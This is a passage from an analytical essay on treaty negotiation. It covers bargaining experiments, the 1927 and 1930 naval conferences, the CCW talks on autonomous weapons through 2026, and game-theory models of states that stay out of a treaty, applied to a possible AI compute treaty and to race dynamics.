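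Druckman's *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1993) converts the results of such experiments to a common scale of correlations. A value of 0 means the condition made no difference, and the square of the value gives the share of the variation it explains. In Bernard Bass's 1966 experiment, pairs bargained over nine issues without a deadline. People who had planned strategies took much longer to agree than people who had studied the issues (0.67), but conceded only slightly less (0.17). Druckman's own 1968 experiment used four issues and a deadline, and planning a strategy had a much stronger effect on concessions (0.48, or about 23 per cent of the variation). In its study groups, according to Druckman's *Prenegotiation experience*, some participants talked informally with teammates and others studied the issues together with an opposing representative.

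The difference in concessions between the two experiments may come from the deadline and the shorter list of issues. Bass also suspected that some of his study groups had been planning strategies anyway, which would have hidden part of the effect. *Dogmatism, prenegotiation experience, and simulated group representation as determinants of dyadic behavior*, an earlier experiment by Druckman, found almost no effect of preparation on concessions (0.03), which he blames on vague instructions about how to prepare. The experiment was fairly large, with 15 runs in each of eight combinations of conditions. It also found that people representing an organisation conceded about as much as people representing only themselves (0.05).

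Other experimenters had constituents watch the bargaining. In a 1981 study by Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and a colleague, negotiators whose teammates could see the talks compromised moderately less than those whose teammates could not (effects of 0.26 to 0.29 on three measures). The effect was larger (0.39) in a 1970 study by Bert Brown, in which participants had to describe embarrassing feelings to an audience and lost money if they departed from their instructions. The threat of losing face may therefore matter more than simply being watched.

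Across the experiments Druckman collected, the strongest effects on concessions came from preparation and from whether negotiators saw the task as a contest or a shared problem, each averaging 0.39. The average effect was 0.28 for being observed and 0.24 for representing a group. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1994), the journal version of his analysis, covered nine variables. Preparation was still among the strongest, but being observed was now among the weakest. This evidence suggests that holding talks in private would help less than changing how delegates prepare.

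These effects are probably stronger among diplomats than among volunteers. Diplomats answer to superiors, and Druckman found that representatives conceded less when they were part of a hierarchy. Diplomats also prepare for months instead of minutes, and a concession can damage their careers.

*The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility* describes a simulated conference on industrial emissions that Druckman ran with scientists at a research institute near Vienna and again with diplomats at the Vienna Academy. One version combined conditions that should encourage compromise, such as studying the issues and light media coverage, and another combined their opposites. The difference in concessions was 0.59 for the two samples together, compared with an average of 0.31 in experiments that changed one condition at a time. Because the conditions changed together, the simulation can't show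 how much of the difference came from preparation.

It also raised doubts about two of the laboratory findings. Participants rated media coverage as an important influence on their decisions, although being watched had only a modest effect in the laboratory. They also became more flexible when they faced tough opponents, whereas laboratory bargainers had held firm. The finding on preparation had more support, since participants reported that planning a strategy made them less willing to compromise. That finding probably applies to diplomats too, though the size of the effect on a real treaty is unknown.

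### Cruisers at Geneva, 1927

Two conferences held three years apart on the same naval dispute allow a comparison outside the laboratory. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. It also limited cruisers, which were smaller, faster ships that protected trade routes, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva to close this gap. France and Italy declined, and the other three met from 20 June to 4 August 1927.

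The Americans opened by proposing a ceiling on total cruiser tonnage of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British Admiralty had concluded that the empire needed seventy cruisers. At 7,500 tons each, the size Britain favoured for most of them, seventy ships would come to 525,000 tons.

The dispute over guns was worse because it was harder to compromise on. Britain had bases around the world and wanted many small cruisers, so it proposed to restrict the number of ships with 8-inch guns and limit the rest to 6-inch guns. The US Navy had few overseas bases, so it wanted large, long-range ships and insisted on the right to arm them with 8-inch guns. Each navy had based its demands on its own geography, and the governments had done little to compare them before the delegations presented them in public on the first day.

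This resembles the pattern Putnam describes, in which the department that cares most about a subject writes the position on it. The naval officers were probably right about what each fleet would need in a war. But nobody had asked them what the other government could accept, and the political leaders had not decided how much naval strength they would give up for a treaty. The British cabinet was divided. Lord Cecil, one of its two chief delegates, resigned from the government after the conference because he thought it should have compromised.

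### London, 1930

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister in June. Hoover's representative at the League of Nations disarmament talks had already proposed a "yardstick", a formula that would consider a ship's age and guns as well as its tonnage, so that two different fleets could be rated equal. MacDonald spent the summer negotiating with the new American ambassador, Charles Dawes, and visited Hoover in October. By then Britain had reduced the number of cruisers it sought from seventy to fifty, and the two governments still disagreed mainly over whether the United States should have eighteen or twenty-one cruisers with 8-inch guns.

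The conference opened in London on 21 January 1930, and the powers signed a treaty on 22 April. Article 16 set these limits for cruisers, in tons:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal, 1927 | 250,000–300,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 150,000–180,000 |
| London treaty, 1930 | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Of which, guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
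| Of which, smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

The United States got its eighteen large cruisers, and Britain got more of the small ones. Article 18 let the Americans replace each of their last three large cruisers with 15,166 tons of smaller ones. If they replaced all three, their total would rise to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. The negotiators never agreed on a formula for the yardstick, but the idea let both governments say they had parity while each kept the kind of fleet it wanted. A compute treaty may need a similar way to account for differences in algorithms.

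The Admiralty's demand for seventy cruisers turned out to be negotiable, which suggests that part of the deadlock in 1927 came from a negotiating position rather than an unavoidable conflict of interest. But the two conferences differed in more than MacDonald's talks with Hoover. MacDonald led a new government that wanted a treaty more than its predecessor had. In February 1929 Congress had authorised fifteen large cruisers, so without an agreement Britain faced an expensive race against a richer country. The Washington treaty also allowed the powers to start replacing old battleships in 1931, and the London treaty saved them money by postponing this until the end of 1936. The Wall Street crash matters less to the comparison than it might seem, because the two leaders had already settled most of the bargain during MacDonald's visit.

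The 1929 talks seem to have worked because the leaders were willing to overrule their naval staffs and had time to do it in private. If Coolidge and the previous British government had held similar talks in 1926, they would probably still have disagreed, but they would have learned that their navies' figures were far apart before announcing them, and could have postponed the conference.

Japan went to London publicly committed to its navy's demand for 70 per cent of American strength in large cruisers. The treaty gave it 60 per cent. To make this easier to accept, the Americans agreed not to complete their last three large cruisers before 1936. Until then Japan would have 108,400 tons against 150,000, or 72 per cent. The Japanese government accepted this compromise, which was of the kind Schelling later recommended, but the naval general staff did not agree that it met the demand. Putnam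 notes that the Japanese constitution was read as giving the military a special role in approving the treaty, and the government had to force it through against the staff's opposition. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of the wound the following year. At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference meant to renew the limits agreed in London.

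## The forum's mandate and the rule of consensus

At Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930, the naval powers disagreed about cruisers, but they all accepted that they were there to negotiate a treaty. In many arms control forums today, governments have not agreed even on that, and some spend years resisting any mandate that would let the forum negotiate.

### Verbs and their objects

Delegates argue over the verb in a mandate because it determines what they must do to fulfill it. Several verbs lie between "discuss" and "negotiate". "Consider" requires little more than "discuss". "Formulate" requires delegates to write a text, though nobody has to treat it as a set of rules. "Elaborate" suggests a fuller text. The word "negotiate" can also have consequences at home. American officials, for example, need high-level State Department approval before they negotiate a treaty, under the Circular 175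 procedure.

The object of the verb in a mandate matters at least as much as the verb itself. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. In 2007 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to "negotiate" only "a proposal" on cluster munitions, and by the end of 2011 they had failed to agree on one. They had done better with a 2002 mandate to negotiate "an instrument", which can mean either a treaty or guidelines, on the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. They adopted a binding protocol within a year, and Russia and the United States both joined it later.

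### A veto at the start and at the end

Under consensus, a state that dislikes a decision can let it pass by staying silent or block it by objecting. This veto applies to the agenda, the choice of chair and the admission of observers, as well as to the mandate and the final text.

The history of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that a government that wants no treaty at all is safer blocking the start of talks than waiting to block the finished treaty or refusing to join it. In August 1996 India refused to let the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus forum in Geneva, adopt the text. Because the text was already finished, Australia could take it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India has never signed, and the treaty cannot enter into force without India, but India did not prevent the treaty from existing or other countries from treating testing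 as illegitimate.

### The fissile material treaty

Governments have been trying to start talks on fissile material for even longer than on autonomous weapons. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. In December 1993 the General Assembly called for a treaty to end its production for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, which now has 65 members, seemed the natural place to negotiate the treaty, and Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, asked the members what mandate they could accept. They disagreed mainly about whether the treaty should deal with existing stocks, as Pakistan and others wanted, or cover only future production, as India and the established nuclear powers wanted.

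Shannon's report of March 1995 got round the problem by proposing that the Conference set up a committee to negotiate a verifiable ban on production, and that any delegation could raise the question of stocks once the talks had begun. This "Shannon mandate" was the strongest kind available, a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the members didn't act on it for three years, partly because some of them wanted talks on general nuclear disarmament to start at the same time. They set up the committee in August 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and it met for a few weeks. The Conference has to agree on its programme of work every year, so the committee lapsed at the end of the session, and in 1999 the members could not agree to revive it.

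Several governments raised later obstacles. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in outer space, which the United States opposed. In 2004 the Bush administration announced that effective verification was not achievable, which reopened the dispute over the mandate. In May 2009 the members adopted a programme that included negotiations, but Pakistan objected to the arrangements for carrying it out and then openly blocked talks on the treaty for years. In 2026, more than thirty years after Shannon's report, there is still no treaty.

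Pakistan had a clear motive to block the talks, because a ban on new production alone would have preserved India's larger stock. Pakistan also argued that a 2008 exemption allowing India to buy nuclear fuel abroad had freed more Indian uranium for weapons. A majority vote in the Conference could have opened the talks, but it could not have made Pakistan stop producing. Britain, France, Russia and the United States had already announced that they had stopped, so without India and Pakistan the treaty would mostly have made existing halts permanent.

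### Autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2025

The CCW's parties have at least been able to keep meeting on autonomous weapons. Their mandates became more specific over the years:

| Decided in | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss" questions about the technology | Informal meetings, 2014 to 2016 |
| 2016 | Build on those meetings in a formal expert group | Guiding principles in 2019, no recommendations in 2021 |
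| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | More meetings in 2022 and 2023 |
| 2023 | "Further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Due by 2028 |

The 2019 principles stated that existing law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Governments could accept this easily because it added no new obligations. When the expert group tried to go further in 2021, it failed to agree on any recommendations, according to Acheson's report from Geneva, *From "constructive ambiguity" to unambiguous destruction* (2021). That December the CCW's Sixth Review Conference failed to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) attributes this mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The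 United States had instead proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which few others wanted. The conference settled on ten days of meetings in 2022, if there was money for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted this but also pointed out that the mandate, though vague, allowed governments to respond effectively if they chose to (ICRC 2021).

The 2023 mandate gave the group until the end of 2026 to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could treat the result as an early draft of one, and opponents as a draft of guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept to this compromise. Opening its last session, he reminded delegates of their task and added "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

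### The elements of September 2026

*Rolling text* (2025) sets out the draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had by December 2025. The draft described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Agreement on each formulation was provisional until the group reached consensus on the whole text, so a state could accept a paragraph for months and withdraw its agreement on the last day.

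In March 2026 the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of this draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. But the American position had hardened over the previous six months, according to a senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its view of the draft. One diplomat took these approaches as a sign that the Americans wanted consensus, which may be right, since a government planning to veto the draft would not need allies.

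The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethics, and whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. The text also no longer referred to international law as a whole, only to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Many of these cuts affected provisions that most states supported. The text still described the weapons, affirmed that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

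States reached consensus even on this text only because they held different views of its purpose. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or a basis for one. Human Rights Watch considered the same text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of opening them, including 70 parties to the CCW, which could take part in its decisions.

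### The votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes give some idea of what governments would do without the consensus rule. The figures below come from the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8 |
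| 2024 | 161 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9 |

The eight that abstained in 2023 were China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The nine in 2026 included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China has kept up what a French researcher quoted in the article calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

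The Assembly asked for more with each resolution. In 2023 it only requested a report on states' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. By 2026 it was calling for negotiations. Support hardly changed, which suggests that most governments are comfortable with the idea of a treaty, though voting for a resolution commits them to little. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in the next two years, after a change of president.

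### Five days in Geneva

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. Member states had trouble finding a president for it. The Eastern European group gave up its turn to nominate one, which did not surprise Reaching Critical Will (2025), WILPF's disarmament programme, because states had used procedural arguments to prevent substantial debate at earlier meetings. Julien Thöni of Switzerland eventually became president.

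Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by objecting to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, taking part in the debate. Six hours of consultations did not settle the matter, though the Russian representative promised Thöni "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which relays a Guardian report. Delegates spent much of the week in informal sessions behind closed doors.

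Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed in advance that the conference launch negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he reports the successive drafts closely. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in brackets. Some delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".

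On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing humanitarian law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Løvold says nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. The supporters of a treaty then gave ground through the night:

1. They changed "framework protocol" to "protocol".
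2. They replaced that with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
3. They dropped the presumption, leaving an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

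By this time technicians preparing the opening of the world chess championship had taken over the hall, and the delegates had crowded into a smaller room upstairs, where they finished shortly before five. The agreed verb is "elaborate" in the English wording that Løvold quotes, though Yeni Şafak gave it as "develop". The expert group that writes the instrument may also recommend whether it should be binding.

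The fourth draft was already a large concession because it no longer committed anyone to a binding result. Consensus would also have given every state another veto at the end. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". It had reason to object to "negotiate", since the mandate on unexploded munitions had shown that negotiating an "instrument" could lead to a binding protocol. But Russia had sponsored the cybercrime convention, so it also knew that a mandate to "elaborate" could lead to a treaty.

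Løvold reports a rumor among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to lack instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If he did say it, he may have been telling the truth. But his government had known for months that the conference would consider a negotiating mandate, and had voted against every resolution since 2023, so the missing instructions look more like a refusal than an oversight.

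### The United States and the Europeans

Observers disagree about how much the United States contributed to this result. Løvold blames both powers in his headline and describes them chipping away at the text together. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that one diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had sought a consensus text while Russia had acted in bad faith. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought that other countries were sheltering behind Russia and said "nobody's innocent".

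These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. The United States opposed a binding treaty throughout, helped to weaken the September elements and, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, proposed that any negotiations last five years. By the last night the draft contained no commitment to a treaty, so the United States had much less reason to object. Russia blocked that draft, which American resistance had probably helped to weaken.

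The British, French and German positions are less clear. According to Antena 3's summary of the Guardian, all three opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The summary also lists European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or open to one. Pravda.ru's *UN CCW Talks on Autonomous Weapons Stall Over Binding Treaty Opposition*, a weak source, puts France and Germany among at least fifty countries that wanted binding controls on a strict timetable. France seems to have been seeking support for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, which reporters could describe either way. None of the three governments voted against the Assembly's call for negotiations in October. In 2021 Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale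 Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Outright opposition from Germany would therefore be surprising, but the British position is harder to judge from this evidence.

### Whether new law is needed

The United States argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whether it uses a rifle or an autonomous drone. On this view, guidance on applying the existing rules would be more useful than new rules. The American delegation said in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires. Russia also says that existing law is enough, and Stern adds that Russia does not want to restrict itself in advance.

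Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules depend on a person who can judge an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. It is then unclear how that person could weigh the harm to civilians. In den Bosch pointed to a related gap in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*: humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The American position partly answers this, because a person who uses an unpredictable weapon may already be breaking the law. But if so, writing the point into a protocol would change little for a law-abiding army, and the Americans resisted even the word "predictability" in a non-binding text.

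The other argument for a treaty concerns time. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out why the group, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate. They argued that experts had already identified the elements and that armies might soon come to depend on the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Meyer, whose country was one of the seven that proposed negotiations, told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. A year would have been short for governments that disagreed on whether to have a treaty at all, though the protocol on unexploded munitions took no longer.

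After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", Anews reported. She is right about the mandate, since the experts may recommend a protocol in 2028, but any of the 128 parties will then be able to block it.

### What a majority could have done

Human Rights Watch (2022) attributed the CCW's failures to four causes: the consensus rule, missing deadlines, threats to inclusivity and the lack of a common purpose. Many campaigners blame the consensus rule for all of these failures, but a different voting rule would not have created a common purpose.

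A simple majority vote would have supplied a mandate to open negotiations, since the 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted are more than half of 128. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already pointed out a way to try this inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can have the UN Secretary-General call a conference on a new protocol. But that conference must adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia would presumably have claimed its veto again when the conference came to adopt the protocol. Even under the default two-thirds rule for adopting treaties, the protocol would need 86 votes if every party voted, 16 more than the 70 parties already on record.

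If the majority had got its protocol anyway, it would probably have been stronger than the September elements, with rules on design and predictability. A CCW protocol enters into force once twenty states have consented, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly have stayed out, and China might have. Ukraine, which the Guardian counted among the countries open to a protocol, would have had to consider giving up weapons that Russia kept. Several European countries have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear Russia, so states near the front might not have signed either.

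Under the consensus rule, the willing states have worked for more than a decade on a text that Russia and the United States could weaken without promising to join anything. The rule also lets a country such as China avoid a choice as long as another country objects first. It is supposed to produce agreements that include the major powers, and occasionally it has. The CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons by consensus in October 1995. They were able to agree because the United States, the most important potential objector, had changed its position, with the Pentagon renouncing the weapons weeks earlier.

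States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW. The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by vote, and in den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed. So far the 163 states that voted for negotiations have not started a separate process. Some of them probably supported the resolution only because it did not commit them to a treaty. Others still hope to include the countries that build most of the weapons, which a General Assembly vote cannot oblige to join.

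## When a major power stays out

If the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons write one outside the CCW, they will probably do so without Russia and the United States. Some treaties have worked fairly well without major powers, and others have achieved almost nothing. Success depends partly on how the missing state stays out, but mostly on whether the other states can get what they want without it.

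### From absence to withdrawal

A government that doesn't attend a conference loses its influence over the text. If the conference decides by consensus, the government also loses its veto, so opponents of a treaty usually attend. A major power's absence can still weaken the result. France and Italy declined to take part in the 1927 Geneva naval conference, and they could have gone on building cruisers without limit even if Britain, Japan and the United States had reached an agreement there.

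Abstaining is a way of taking part, and it usually helps a text pass. The Soviet Union abstained in 1946 when a UN commission approved a plan to control atomic energy, so nobody voted against it. Conferences normally leave abstentions out of the count. If 150 states attend the compute conference and 40 abstain, the number of votes needed for a two-thirds majority falls from 100 to 74, and the 40 can still decide later whether to sign.

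A state that doesn't sign has no duties under the treaty, but it can usually join later by accession, a single step that replaces signature and ratification. A state that signs but doesn't ratify must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and it may sit on the bodies that prepare for entry into force. The risk is that other governments take on the treaty's burdens because they expect the signatory to ratify.

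Withdrawal can do more harm than never joining, because by then the other members have given something up. If a country left the compute treaty after five years, the remaining members would already have dismantled or postponed their own training programmes, and the departing country would know from inspections how far behind they were.

### Ten equal states

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why states stay out of agreements that would benefit them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so each state must find it worthwhile to remain a member. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) sets out the usual model in three stages. Countries first decide separately whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, and after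 that each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and the members don't want to change the terms.

Suppose there are ten equal states. A state that exercises restraint gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If only one state does so, it has a net loss of 2.5. If all ten do, each receives 10 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

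| States in the agreement | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because they would drop the restraint | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

Three members would each give up 3.5 to receive 3, so they would agree to do nothing. Four members gain 0.5 each, and none of them leaves, because the other three would then abandon the agreement and the leaver would gain nothing. A fifth member gains 1.5 by staying but would gain 4 by leaving, because the other four would carry on. Larger groups break up for the same reason. A state that left an agreement of all ten would gain 9 instead of 6.5.

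Only the group of four is stable. The ten states gain a total of 26 out of a possible 65, and most of the 26 goes to the six outside the group. With a hundred states, the stable group would still have four members and would achieve about 4 per cent of what full cooperation could. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, which gives a stable group of three however many countries there are.

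A higher cost of restraint makes the group larger but leaves its members with less to gain. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten states would have to take part before restraint was worth doing, and each would gain only 0.5.

Real governments deal with one another for decades, so they could threaten to abandon the whole agreement if anyone left. But if one state left the group of ten, the nine others would each give up a gain of 5.5 by abandoning it, so the leaver can expect them to continue. Barrett also modelled repeated dealings, assuming that countries would renegotiate instead of carrying out such a punishment, and the agreements still achieved little.

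Members can also penalize states that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. In the ten-state example, suppose each member's refusal to trade reduces an outsider's gain by 0.6 and leaves the member's own gain unchanged. A state facing four members would still stay out, because it would gain 1.6 outside and only 1.5 inside. Facing five, it would join, because it would gain 2.5 inside and only 2 outside. Every remaining state would then want to join too. If the treaty took effect only once six states had joined, none of the six would be bound before the others.

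Barrett and Dannenberg warn that trade measures against countries outside a treaty become much less reliable if those countries can retaliate. In their experiment with volunteers, groups that needed a majority to link cooperation to trade tried it less often than groups in which any one player could impose the link, but they were more likely to coordinate successfully and did better overall. Members of a compute treaty could refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. That would put pressure on most countries, but less on one that makes its own chips or controls minerals that chipmakers need.

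### When one absentee can spoil everything

In a weakest-link problem, the state that does the least determines the outcome for everyone. Smallpox eradication was an example, because any country where the virus still circulated could have reinfected the rest.

Suppose each of the ten states again gives up 3.5 by exercising restraint, but now receives 10 if all of them do so and nothing if even one does not. If the other nine take part, the tenth gains 6.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to free-ride. Full cooperation is therefore stable, but so is no cooperation at all, because a state that expects another to stay out would lose 3.5 by joining and get nothing in return.

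A state should then join if it thinks there is more than a 35 per cent chance that all nine others will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to think each of them about 89 per cent likely to join. With only two states, 35 per cent confidence in the other would be enough. Joining is therefore much easier to justify when few states are capable of doing the damage.

Fear of a catastrophe can also make cooperation stable, if everyone knows what would trigger it. Barrett discusses an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which players in groups of six had €40 each and could not talk to one another. If a group contributed at least €120 in total, its players kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Five of the ten groups failed to reach €120.

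Barrett argues that a treaty would have saved the players. It would ask each of the six to contribute €20. If one withdrew, the other five would cut their total contribution to €84, just enough that the player who withdrew would do no worse by paying the missing €36 than by risking the catastrophe. The five would keep €23.20 each, but the player who withdrew would keep €4 instead of the €20 left after contributing under the treaty, so nobody would gain by withdrawing.

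This works because the players know that the threshold is €120. If it could lie anywhere in a wide range, each contribution would improve the odds only a little, and players would again do better by free-riding. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the threshold normally ruins coordination, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory test, cooperation did depend heavily on how uncertain the threshold was. This makes a compute ceiling harder to coordinate on, because nobody knows how much training compute would produce an uncontrollable model, and the amount changes as algorithms improve.

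### Which kind of problem AI is

How much a major power's absence matters depends on the risk. Safety research is mostly a free-rider problem, because a country can use another's published findings without paying for them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect countries and companies to spend too little on safety for this reason, but add that a great power may gain enough from such work to do it alone. If a major power stayed out, there would be less research, but the rest would still be useful.

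Misuse of a published model is closer to a weakest-link problem. If one country lets a developer release a model that helps people make biological weapons, restrictions in every other country lose much of their value. More countries will be able to do this as training a model of a given ability gets cheaper.

Loss of control over the most advanced systems is harder to classify. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. On this view, the slower firm's restraint achieves nothing while the leader races, and a pause by the leader helps only until the other firm catches up.

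The firms may still restrain each other. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year, safety research advances at half the speed of a race, and running ahead of it carries a constant risk. Both firms are then better off keeping pace with safety research if that risk is above 5 per cent a year. But one firm might gain by pulling ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh work out when restraint is stable. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only their pacing strategy is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds. They wrote the model for firms but think it may also apply to the United States and China.

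Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take a similar view of the two countries. They call a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race even if it knew the other had stopped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how dangerous AI would have to be for two rival states to pause its development. Each state can race or pause, and the winner of a race has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other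 does. Between these values, each pauses only if it expects the other to. With twice the uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Detection also matters, because a state will cheat only if it expects to get far enough ahead before the others find out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building compliance checks into AI chips, gives an example in which winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state would then gain from cheating only if it had at least a 74 per cent chance of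 winning.

These models all treat a race as one shared danger. If each developer instead ran its own separate 10 per cent risk of a global disaster, two developers would create a combined risk of 19 per cent, and either could cut it to 10 per cent by stopping. Partial membership would then reduce the risk, but free-riding would return, since the remaining developer would benefit from the lower risk and have the market to itself.

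Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies because it hosts so many of the largest. That is plausible if the government thinks the risk is low. But an AI disaster would hurt the United States too, and some of the companies seem to recognize this. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and other American AI executives supported him. Critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

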